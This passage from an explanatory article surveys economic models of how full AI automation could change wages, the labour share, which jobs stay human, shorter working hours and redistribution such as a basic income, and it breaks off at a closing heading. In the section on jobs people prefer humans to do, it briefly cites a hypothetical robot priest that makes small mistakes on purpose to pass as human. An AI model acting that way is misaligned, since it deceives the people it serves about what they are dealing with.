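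Some evidence suggests that it could take a long time. In *Discussion*, a comment on Pascual Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that the quality-adjusted price of ordinary processors fell by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. The specialised chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

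However, a shortage of chips doesn't necessarily make AI scarce. According to figures that Thompson and colleagues cite, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed only a 45-fold improvement. If the cost of running models follows a similar pattern, an AI-hour can become much cheaper without any new chips.

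Smith reposted the essay on the blog Noahpinion about two years later and stressed that well-paid work for everyone is possible rather than certain. Such work requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people. The cost of building chip factories may provide one, since it has doubled about every four years. Energy doesn't, because people need it too, and the owners of AI could bid up its price until others couldn't afford food. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

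### Why adding AI workers could lower wages

Barnett's main argument starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly output responds to each input. If *a* is 0.6, for example, 1 per cent more labour yields about 0.6 per cent more output. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the derivative of output with respect to *L*:

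wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

Because *a* is below 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so more labour lowers the wage. If AI can do everything a worker can, deploying it has the same effect as adding workers. Let *L* be effective labour, human work plus AI work measured in human equivalents, and suppose AI multiplies *L* by 100. With *a* at 0.6 and capital fixed, the wage is multiplied by 100 to the power −0.4, so it falls to about 16 per cent of its old level.

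Capital wouldn't stay fixed, since AI would help build factories and power stations. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the result depends on *b*.

| What changes | Wage compared with before | A $30 wage becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Labour × 100, capital fixed | 16% | $4.75 |
| Labour and capital × 100, b = 0.4 | 100% | $30.00 |
| Labour and capital × 100, b = 0.3 | 63% | $18.93 |
| The same, and technology doubles | 126% | $37.86 |
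| Labour and capital × 10,000, b = 0.3, technology doubles | 80% | $23.89 |

With *b* at 0.4, the exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. AI in effect copies the old economy many times over, with as much equipment per worker as before. With *b* at 0.3, the exponents add up to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is the exponent on something that investment can't increase, such as land. As AI workers are added, each worker, human or AI, has less land to work with.

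The first row describes a possible crash in wages soon after AI becomes capable enough. Barnett notes that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge undertaking. AI workers could therefore multiply faster than the infrastructure they need. The crash would end once investment in infrastructure caught up.

The shortage of land lasts longer. Better technology can offset it for a time, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett argues that technology can't improve for ever. Growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding AI workers keeps pushing wages down. In the past, wages couldn't stay below the cost of feeding a worker, because workers died and the shortage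 of labour raised wages again. With AI, the lower limit is the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of crashing below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance by 2125. The formula shows how much the early date depends on slow investment. With capital fixed, effective labour would have to grow about 5,000-fold to cut a $30 wage to $1. If only land were scarce, with a share of 0.1, labour and capital would both have to grow about 600 trillion-fold.

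But a worker's pay can fall below subsistence well before it reaches $1 if food becomes expensive. In the formula, when labour and capital grow a hundredfold, a worker can rent only a hundredth as much land with an hour's pay as before. Improving *A* doesn't help, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. Only technology that reduces the need for land, such as ways to grow more food per acre, would help. Barnett's long-run case is therefore stronger if we measure wages in food and housing than in goods generally.

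The prediction is about wages only. Barnett is broadly optimistic about living standards, because people could live on investments, government support or charity.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment

The formula above treats AI as a sudden addition to the workforce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* follows wages as machines take over one task after another. The model has four main steps:

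1. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs. Adding up numbers ranks low, and walking over uneven ground ranks high.
2. A frontier moves up the ranking as technology improves. Capital or people can do any task below it, but only people can do the tasks above it.
3. The economy needs some of every task, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another.
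4. Capital spreads over the automated tasks, while workers crowd into the rest. Wages stay above the return on capital for as long as labour is the scarcer of the two.

Each increase in the share of tasks AI can do affects wages in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. It also pushes workers into fewer tasks, which makes labour less scarce. Wages rise early on, when the first effect is larger, and fall later, when the second outweighs it.

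The table applies their formula to an economy with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another. Capital stays fixed, and the wage with no automation is set to 1.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
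| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do 70 per cent of the tasks. At 90 per cent, workers have lost nearly everything they had gained, because so many of them are competing for the tasks that still require a person that they are barely scarcer than machines.

Investment can postpone the fall. If the economy had 100 units of capital per worker when automation reached 90 per cent, the wage would be about 30 instead of 1.2. Machines would be so plentiful that the remaining human tasks would limit output, and employers would pay a lot to get them done. But if automation then reached 100 per cent, the wage would drop to 1 however much capital there was, because no task would need a person.

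So the long run depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it does, as the finite computing power of the brain suggests, automation eventually covers everything and wages collapse, no matter how much people save and invest. If it doesn't, some tasks always remain, and the result depends on how quickly their share shrinks. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages in the long run behave as follows:

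- if the share of human-only tasks shrinks by 1 per cent a year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year;
- at 9 per cent a year, wages grow by 18 per cent, the fastest possible rate;
- at 15 per cent a year, wages grow by only 6 per cent, because investment can't keep up;
- above 18 per cent a year, wages collapse.

These rates come from illustrative values and aren't forecasts. But they show that faster automation can help workers up to a point and then hurt them. In a simulation where AI automates everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In another, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

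*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* has two abstracts, both public in March 2024, that give different conditions for wages to rise forever. In the full paper's abstract, the distribution of task complexity must have a "sufficiently thick infinite tail". In the abstract that the National Bureau of Economic Research published, automation must proceed "sufficiently slowly". When the tail is infinite, the two conditions are equivalent in the model, because a thicker tail and slower automation both reduce the rate at which human-only tasks disappear. Nobody can choose how complex human work is, but governments and companies can influence the pace of automation.

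Farboodi and colleagues doubt that a tail of difficult tasks would protect wages permanently. In their model, extra spending on those tasks may raise wages for a while, but machines learn from the work and wages eventually stagnate.

Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed input such as land makes the outcome worse for wages. When such an input receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after 25, even though some tasks always need people. But if AI also automates research, faster technological progress can make wages grow again after a collapse. Their paper doesn't combine these two effects in one model, so it can't show which would be larger.

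### Restrepo's wage tied to the price of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including physical and social work, if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo discloses in the paper that he has sat on an advisory council for Anthropic since May 2025.

He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Energy and food production are likely examples. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests that hospitality and crafts may belong in this group.

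His first result is that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialise completely. In the first example, comparative advantage meant that the person did the cooking. But if the AI's capacity grew a thousandfold and the number of cooks stayed the same, there would soon be too many reports and too few meals, so the AI would start cooking as well. Similarly, when a large country trades with a small one, the large country often makes both goods, and its costs set their relative prices.

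Once the AI also cooks, the cook's wage equals the value of the compute she saves. She saves 0.04 AI-hours by cooking and would save only 0.01 by writing a report, so she cooks and earns the price of 0.04 AI-hours. People who do supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise someone would automate their work.

In Restrepo's model, output grows in line with compute in the long run, while the value of each unit of compute becomes constant. Wages therefore stop growing even as output continues to rise, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

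The labour share could take decades to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ as of early 2023. By those figures, the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 of the world's 8 billion brains. If compute doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years from then to match everyone's brains, and about seven more for human brains to make up only 1 per cent of total computing power. The labour share could fall sooner, because an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do a particular job.

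Restrepo also argues that AI can't make workers as a group worse off than they were before it existed. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to produce, they would earn their old wages there. Employers elsewhere would therefore have to offer at least as much to keep them. This guarantee has three limits.

The argument covers total wages, so some workers can lose a lot while others gain. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needs land or machinery, it has to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that the total income from wages and land would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

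The third limit is that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Thompson and colleagues object that workers today already benefit from partial automation, and moving from there to full automation might hurt them. In the Korinek and Suh table, the wage is 1 both with no automation and with full automation, so AI hasn't made workers worse off by Restrepo's standard. But someone who earned 4.7 when 70 per cent of tasks were automated would lose nearly four-fifths of her pay under full automation.

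How abruptly wages change depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, employers automate each task only when they can afford the compute, workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but know-how is lacking, employers automate each task as soon as somebody works out how. An accountant whose only remaining skill is giving advice might then see her pay drop as soon as AI can give it, because she had earned extra for doing something no machine could do.

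Wages can keep rising in one extension of the model, where AI also does scientific research, because better technology makes every worker and every computer more productive. For example, if compute grows by 20 per cent a year and ideas get harder to find at a rate of 2 in Restrepo's notation, technology improves by 10 per cent a year and output grows by 30 per cent. His equation for output then implies that wages grow by 10 per cent a year, while the labour share still tends to zero.

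### A falling share and a falling wage

The labour share can shrink without workers getting poorer, although people often treat a fall as proof that they are. The share is total wages divided by national income, so it falls whenever income grows faster than total wages. In the earlier example where labour and capital both grew a hundredfold and *b* was 0.4, a person's wage stayed at $30. But people's share of income fell from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent, because they had become only one in a hundred effective workers.

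Two papers from 2026 find that partial automation can raise wages while lowering the labour share. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the labour share that gives the highest wages depends only on capital per worker. The paper estimates that the actual share is now above that level, so more automation would lower the share and raise the average wage. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages and lowers the labour share if it substitutes for workers only moderately well, but wages fall if it substitutes for them perfectly.

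A worker whose wage stays the same could still be worse off if labour's share of income falls. She would compete for housing with people whose incomes had grown a hundredfold, and Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might gain overwhelming political power. These are good reasons to care about the labour share, but they are separate from how much her employer pays her.

### Why the effect on wages is ambiguous

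*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) argues that theory alone doesn't determine whether full automation raises or lowers wages. In almost any model, output rises and the share of it paid to workers falls. The effect on wages depends on which change is larger, and modest differences in the assumptions can reverse it.

Trammell compares several formulas for an economy in which machines can produce everything without people. The table shows the wage in three of them as capital per worker increases and technology stays constant.

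| Capital per worker | Machines and people are imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes, with a scarce resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 | 0.005 |

In the first case, machines could run the economy alone, but people still add something slightly different, which becomes more valuable as the number of machines grows. Wages rise about fiftyfold, although labour's share of income falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. In the second case, a person adds exactly what a machine would, so wages don't change. In the third, each new machine leaves less of a scarce resource for everyone, and wages collapse.

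Many people think nobody would pay a decent wage for work that a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell replies that if a kilowatt-hour can power an hour of valuable work, power companies will charge more for it. The intuition is right for a single occupation, since many robot cooks would make cooking cheap, but concluding that wages would fall across the whole economy requires a further assumption, such as scarce land.

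Even if robots are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage depends on what a robot costs. Suppose each worker now has $100,000 of equipment, capital earns 40 per cent of income, and a robot does exactly one person's work. In Trammell's model, firms divide their investment between robots and equipment until both earn the same return. At that point every worker, human or robot, has equipment worth two-thirds of the price of a robot. If a robot costs $20,000, each worker has about $13,000 of equipment, and the wage falls to 45 per cent of its old level. If a robot costs $1 million, each has about $667,000, and the wage more than doubles once investment has caught up. The wage ends up unchanged if a robot costs $150,000.

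Trammell uses this kind of reasoning to criticise Korinek and Suh's prediction that wages would collapse. With their starting values, wages fall to about 36 per cent of their initial level. Trammell objects that this figure depends on which features of today's economy they hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes, and that another equally reasonable choice would give a very different number. If Trammell is right, their model still shows how wages can lose the premium that scarcity gave them, but the size of the fall is close to arbitrary.

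More capital doesn't necessarily help workers, even when people and machines aren't perfect substitutes, though some economists assume it must. Owners can move capital to uses that need few people. A building can hold a restaurant kitchen, where people work, or a data centre, which needs hardly anyone. If machine-only production becomes more profitable, owners convert kitchens into data centres, and the remaining cooks have less to work with. In Trammell's example, with capital again earning 40 per cent of income where people work, each doubling of productivity in machine-only production lowers wages by 37 per cent. Wages avoid falling only if the technology that helps people improves at least two-thirds as fast as machine-only production does. This result doesn't require a shortage of land.

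### Which assumptions lead to which wages

The models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because each one describes a different combination of assumptions.

| Can machines replace people? | Land and energy | Investment and technology | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all but a lasting tail of tasks | Not limiting | Investment keeps pace with automation | Rise |
| In all but a lasting tail of tasks | Not limiting | Automation outruns investment for a few years | Collapse, then recover |
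| In every task, but imperfectly | Not limiting | Capital grows and the tools people use keep improving | Rise |
| Perfectly, in every task | Not limiting | Compute grows, other technology stays constant | Settle at the cost of replacing a person, then stay flat |
| Perfectly, in every task | Not limiting | AI also speeds up research | Settle at that cost, then rise more slowly than output |
| Perfectly, in every task | Not limiting | AI multiplies faster than buildings and machinery | Collapse until investment catches up |
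| Perfectly, in every task | Limiting | Technology stops improving | Collapse for good |

The effect on wages depends most on whether machines can perfectly replace people. That depends partly on customers, because if enough of them will pay extra for a human doctor or waiter, machines will remain imperfect substitutes for people however capable AI becomes.

How much land and energy matter depends on how much the economy grows. Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation near present conditions, because natural resources receive a small share of income today. If that share is 3 per cent instead of the 10 per cent assumed earlier, a hundredfold increase in labour and capital lowers wages by only 13 per cent. But the share could rise as land and energy became scarcer, and an economy a hundred times larger would be far from present conditions.

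The speed of investment matters mainly in the first years, because people who have lost their income can't wait for new factories to be built. Workers are most at risk in those years if AI is cheap and plentiful but everything it works with is scarce. If wages were falling for that reason, the owners of power stations, machinery and well-placed land would be earning unusually high returns.

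## Identifying paid work that could remain for people

People who go to a concert want to watch somebody play, so a flawless recording is a poor substitute, however cheap it is. Customers like these could keep some work for people even after full automation. To judge how much work, and for how long, it helps to ask why anyone still pays a person to do a given job. There are four possible reasons:

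- machines can't do the work;
- a machine would cost more;
- law or trust requires a person;
- buyers want a person.

Most jobs involve more than one of these reasons to employ a person. A simple test is to imagine an equally skilled machine that costs almost nothing and see which reasons remain. If none do, people can still find work, but only for less than the machine costs.

### How long each reason lasts

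Some work remains for people only because machines can't do it well enough, and it will last only until developers build machines that can. Forecasts of when that will happen range from a few years for much computer work to several decades for all occupations.

People's cost advantage over machines can disappear faster than it seems. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, suppose that the cost of replacing a person halves every two years. If the machine costs *m* and a person's subsistence costs *c*, the machine becomes cheaper after 2 × log₂(*m*/*c*) years. A machine that costs $1 billion would cost $1,000 after about 40 years. By the same formula, a robot cleaner that costs $237 an hour because a leading AI model controls it would match a cleaner's $17 wage in under eight years. The assumed halving is based on the history of computer chips, and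 the costs of motors and land may not fall at that rate.

Laws that require a person to do a job last as long as legislators keep them, which could be a year or indefinitely. How long trust protects a job depends on why people prefer to trust a human. If they expect a human to make fewer mistakes, that advantage ends once machines have a better record. It may last longer if they want someone to hold responsible, since a court can punish a negligent accountant but not software. But a company could accept the liability instead, as the operator of a driverless taxi does.

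Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that survive because buyers want a person, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They point out that such jobs last only if buyers can tell a person from a machine, prefer the person even when the machine has an equal or better record, and have enough income to pay for that preference. The first condition might fail if a robot priest made small mistakes on purpose to pass as human. A law requiring machines to identify themselves would help with that condition but not with the other two.

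### Judge, nurse, musician and tax preparer

| Job | Can machines do it? | Would a machine cost less? | Does law or trust require a person? | Do buyers want a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Much of the research and drafting | Yes, for those tasks | Yes | Many probably do |
| Nurse | Records and advice, but little hands-on care | Not yet for hands-on care | Yes, for licensed tasks | Often |
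| Live musician | The sound, but not the human performance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tax preparer | Most of a routine return | Yes | Rarely | Some do |

Judges have the strongest legal protection, because a court's authority comes from a constitution that assumes human judges. Korinek and Juelfs argue that well-calibrated AI judges could be more accurate and more humane, so that insisting on a person might one day seem brutish. Even if the law never changes, protecting the role doesn't guarantee how many people will fill it. If AI cut a judge's research and drafting time to a fifth, the judge could hear more cases, and the government could either shorten the queues or appoint fewer judges. In any case, the United States has only tens of thousands of judges.

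Nursing employs far more people, with over three million registered nurses in the United States, but much of its current protection from automation comes from robots being clumsy. If robots became dexterous enough, licensing and patients' preferences would still protect some of the work. Those preferences probably vary by task. A patient may want a person with her when she hears bad news but prefer a machine to a stranger for help with washing.

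A preference for people protects work only where the person is part of what the customer is buying. Musicians, for example, have competed with cheap recordings for over a century. Live performance survived, but thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs when films acquired soundtracks. Those audiences had come for the film and didn't need to see anybody play.

The tax preparer has the least protection of the four. Americans may file their own returns, and federal law doesn't require a paid preparer to pass an exam. An accountant who audits a company's accounts is safer, because the law requires a qualified person to sign them. Some clients will also pay for a familiar person who can calm them when they get a letter from the tax office.

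### When a mix of person and machine is cheapest

A firm may save the most money by automating most of a task and leaving the rest to a person, because the last gains in accuracy tend to cost the most. Suppose a firm has 10,000 receipts to sort each year and pays a person $1 to sort each one. A system that handles 90 per cent of them costs $1,000 a year, one that handles 99 per cent costs $5,000, and one that handles 99.9 per cent costs $25,000. If a person sorts whatever the system can't, the total yearly cost is $2,000 with the first system, $5,100 with the second and $25,010 with the third, compared with $10,000 if a person sorts every receipt.

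| Share sorted by AI | One firm pays for the system | 100 firms share it | 10,000 firms share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 90% | $2,000 | $1,010 | About $1,000 |
| 99% | $5,100 | $150 | About $100 |
| 99.9% | $25,010 | $260 | About $13 |

A firm bearing the cost of automation alone should automate 90 per cent of its receipts and keep a person for the other thousand, but when many firms share the cost, it makes financial sense to automate almost all of them.

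*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates these costs for computer vision, using experiments that trained models for particular tasks. For a choice between two categories, such as whether or not a part is defective, a small system could save about 80 per cent of the labour. With four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large, the saving rose only to 91 per cent. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the saving from 35 to 75 per cent.

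Li and colleagues then applied their model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. If each firm needs its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8 per cent of the pay for those tasks, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. They conclude from this and the rising cost of accuracy that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a step towards full automation.

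But Li and colleagues also estimate that if the whole economy could share one system for each task, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for 99.6 per cent of the pay, and full automation for 95.8 per cent. They treat this as an upper limit, but general-purpose AI is much closer to the shared case than to a system built for one firm, since thousands of firms rent the same model. The cost of accuracy is therefore a good reason to expect mixed teams for complicated or unusual tasks, but little reason to expect them everywhere.

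How much of a job AI could take on also depends on the kind of task. If firms in the same industry share systems, vision AI could replace 24 per cent of an airport security screener's working time but only 6 per cent of a zoologist's. Screeners mostly sort images into a few categories, while zoologists may have to distinguish over 250. These figures cover only vision, not language or other abilities, and the visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4 per cent of total American pay.

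Partial automation can still eliminate most of the jobs in an office. Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 people. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. He also worries about how people will learn the profession if AI does the junior work, and he distinguishes repeating the council's past work from working out what it should do next. A council that kept all 35 people might produce much better advice, if a president wanted it.

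### Why bottleneck work pays well for a while

The tasks that AI leaves to people can become more valuable. Suppose each of an accountant's clients needs 50 minutes of paperwork and 10 minutes of advice, and pays $90. If AI does the paperwork for almost nothing, she can see six clients an hour. Her advice is then a bottleneck task, because her firm can't serve more clients without more of it.

Whether accountants gain depends on how many new clients they get. If the fee falls to $30 and the number of clients grows sixfold, every accountant still has a full week's work and brings in $180 an hour instead of $90. If the number of clients only doubles, two-thirds of the accountants' hours disappear, and competition for the remaining work pushes down their pay.

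A task can therefore be essential and still pay badly. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of an economy that needs somebody to switch on the machines every morning. Nothing can be produced without that worker, but one person is enough, so competition from everyone else who could do the job drives the wage down.

Workers can no longer earn a premium for a bottleneck task once machines can do it. If AI gives equally good advice for $5 an hour, an accountant can charge more than that only to clients who need or want a person. In the past, workers could move to another task that machines couldn't do, but full automation would leave no such tasks.

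### Whether buyers will pay for a person

Experiments show that people often react badly when they learn they are dealing with a machine. In a 2019 study by Xueming Luo and colleagues, more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't say it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent.

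The same experiment shows that the preference is fragile, since the customers had no complaint when they didn't know. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found something similar with poetry in 2024. Readers asked whether poems were by well-known poets or by a chatbot imitating them were right only 46.6 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Readers also rated the chatbot's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

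Neither experiment measured how much extra people would pay for human work over many years. That amount may have to be large for people to keep the work. If a machine costs $5 an hour and a person needs $30, the buyer has to pay six times as much for the person, so a customer willing to pay only 20 per cent more will still choose the machine.

Demand for human company could, in principle, employ a whole workforce. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, estimates that Americans work about 270 billion hours a year. That would give each of 340 million people about 2.2 hours of one-to-one attention a day. Small children and frail old people already need more than that. But a musician playing to 1,000 people uses a thousandth as much labour per customer each hour as someone working one-to-one, so employment would depend on people wanting tutors,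 carers and companions much more than they want shows.

They would also need to spend enough on human labour. Wages now make up roughly 60 per cent of American income. In an economy ten times as large, people would have to spend only 6 per cent of their income on human labour to keep total wages at today's level. But if most income goes to a small group of owners, their tastes will determine the demand. A billionaire can employ a large household staff, but has only 24 hours a day for concerts or conversation.

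People will probably keep paying other people to provide care, teach, perform and hold public office. But there is no evidence yet that they would pay enough for most of the workforce to make a good living from such work.

### Whether new tasks will need people

The most hopeful argument from history is that technology creates work as well as removing it. Korinek and Juelfs cite a study by David Autor and two co-authors, which found that 63.5 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. In the models of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation moves tasks from people to machines, while new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage raise demand for labour again. If automation lowers wages, inventors also have more reason to look for profitable new uses for labour.

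General-purpose AI may be able to do the new tasks too. Somebody who loses a job drafting tax returns can't move to checking machine-drafted returns if another AI already checks them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists AI's ability to do new tasks as one of three premises behind forecasts of mass unemployment, along with rapid AI progress and rapid adoption by employers.

The share of work left for people depends on how long each new task stays with them. Suppose that each year new tasks replace 3 per cent of all work, and that machines take over each task after 20 years. The share of work that only people do then settles at about 60 per cent (3 × 20). If machines take over each task after only two years, the share settles at about 6 per cent, even if people invent new tasks as fast as before. The 63.5 per cent figure is evidence that people invented tasks rapidly in the past, but it doesn't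 indicate how quickly AI will learn new ones.

New tasks have some protection from automation because nobody has yet recorded data about them. Their inventors also have to work out what a good result looks like, which is still hard for AI. But the protection is weaker if AI learns new tasks from general knowledge and a written explanation, much as a new employee does.

In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* brought Autor together with Anton Korinek and Martha Gimbel, who heads the Budget Lab at Yale, to discuss whether AI would cause a jobs apocalypse. According to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, Autor said that technology automates work, complements it and creates new expertise. He doesn't expect a world where "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value". Even if he is right, many workers could still lose, because these abilities could have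 some economic value and still earn a low wage.

Korinek and Juelfs make the opposing case that no physical or economic law guarantees that the pattern of the last 250 years will continue. Before then, living standards had barely risen for most people. In the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, Gimbel instead says that the pressing question about a technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?" Even if new tasks balance the loss of old ones in the long run, that is little help to a 55-year-old who loses her job before the new ones appear.

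Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is too small to represent the profession.

### Fewer hours instead of fewer jobs

If an economy needs less labour, everyone could work less instead of some people losing their jobs. Baker's figures put the average American work year at 1,800 hours, compared with 1,690 in Canada, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany. He asks what would happen if AI raised productivity by a third in ten years. The same output would take 202.5 billion hours instead of 270 billion, so 150 million workers could all keep their jobs at 1,350 hours a year, about the German level. (Baker's own answer is 1,200 hours, but that would require productivity to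 rise by half.)

Baker's *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb* proposes old policy tools. Employers would have to pay overtime after 34 or 36 hours a week instead of 40, and the extra pay for overtime would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. Workers would also get at least two weeks of paid holiday, as well as paid sick days and family leave.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in Fortune (2026) that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. The number of hours worked is the same, but everybody has a job with a three-day week, while 40 per cent unemployment leaves some people with no wage. Fortune adds that employers aren't giving workers the time back, even where AI has cut an eight-hour task to two hours.

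Pay is a more serious problem. A worker whose hours fall from 1,800 to 1,350 a year needs a third more per hour to earn the same. Employers can afford that if she produces a third more per hour, but they may not offer it unless workers have enough bargaining power. Hours are also hard to share between occupations, since a hospital short of surgeons can't use the spare hours of bookkeepers.

Shorter working hours are most useful for sharing out paid work when AI makes people more productive, and they help much less under full automation. If productivity rose tenfold and output stayed the same, a worker who had worked 1,800 hours a year would be needed for 180. If AI could also do that remaining work for $5 an hour, employers would have no reason to pay people more than that, and workers could not live on their wages however the hours were divided.

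### Phasing out work

At that point people would need income from something other than wages. Korinek and Juelfs ask who should then work. They model a person who values free time and whatever she can spend above the cost of subsistence. Let *T* be her income from other sources, *c₀* the cost of subsistence, and *w* what she would earn if she worked all her available time. When *T* exceeds *c₀*, she should work only if

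w > v′(1) ÷ u′(T − c₀)

where *v′*(1) is the value of the first bit of free time she gives up and *u′* is the value of an extra dollar. If both values follow logarithms, the condition becomes simply *w* > *T* − *c₀*. With subsistence at $15,000 and a yearly dividend of $45,000, for example, she should work only if working all the time would earn her more than $30,000. AI could raise the dividend and lower what her work is worth, until stopping is the better choice.

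Korinek and Juelfs conclude that, for society as a whole, work should end first for people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. Many welfare systems do the reverse and require people with low earning power to work. People who value the structure or purpose of a job could keep working even if their work had no market value.

Losing a job often harms people's health and family life as well as their income. Korinek and Juelfs respond that retirement, on average, makes people happier, so the harm may come partly from the stigma of unemployment. But retirees have usually had a career and expected to stop, so a 25-year-old who never finds paid work might react very differently. Work can also benefit other people, through social ties and political stability. This could justify subsidising jobs, though Korinek and Juelfs expect society could find better ways to provide those benefits in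 the long run.

The plan also depends on somebody continuing to pay the dividend. In the model, an imaginary planner distributes income to maximise everyone's welfare, but real governments answer to particular groups, and people who no longer work can't put pressure on them by striking.

### Sharing the income from capital

The most direct method is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no work requirement. In 2022, paying every American $1,000 a month would have used almost all of the federal government's revenue. Korinek and Juelfs therefore recommend starting with a small payment and tying it to the part of national income that doesn't come from labour, so it grows automatically if AI displaces wages. They accept that benefits aimed at people in need are more efficient for now. Baker has no objection in principle but thinks it is politically hopeless, since Democrats couldn't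 get even a modest increase in the child tax credit through the Senate when they controlled Congress and the presidency.

Governments would also need new sources of revenue, because revenue from wage taxes would fall along with wages. Korinek and Juelfs favour taxing pollution, unexpected gains from AI, and land, which owners can't move or make less of. But companies can move profits abroad, and taxing too much of the return on new data centres or robots would discourage people from building them.

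Another approach is to give people a share of the capital. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large companies give shares to a public fund, which would pay every citizen a yearly dividend. Everyone would then gain if AI companies did unexpectedly well, but would lose income when profits fell. Existing shareholders would also resist giving up part of their property.

Private saving won't be enough by itself. The median American family's net worth equalled only about two years of income in 2019, and 47 per cent of families owned no shares, even indirectly. None of these national schemes would help people in countries without large AI companies. Korinek and Juelfs calculated in 2022 that paying everyone in the world even $100 a year would cost $790 billion, about as much as the combined earnings of the ten most profitable companies.

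Less redistribution may be necessary if growth is fast and labour keeps a substantial share of income. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares ten years of 5 per cent growth with ten years at 2 per cent. The faster economy ends up about 34 per cent larger, so labour's share could fall from 60 to about 45 per cent and total labour income would still match that of the slower economy. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that Anthropic's economists have similar figures in an extreme scenario for 2030, with output 32.4 per cent higher and a labour share of 45.2 per cent.

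Those totals don't show who receives the money. An accountant could lose most of her pay while an electrician who wires data centres earned twice as much. If labour's share fell much further, the economy would also have to be larger for workers as a group to break even. At a 10 per cent share, it would have to be six times as large as it would have been without AI.

### What economists asked for in July 2026

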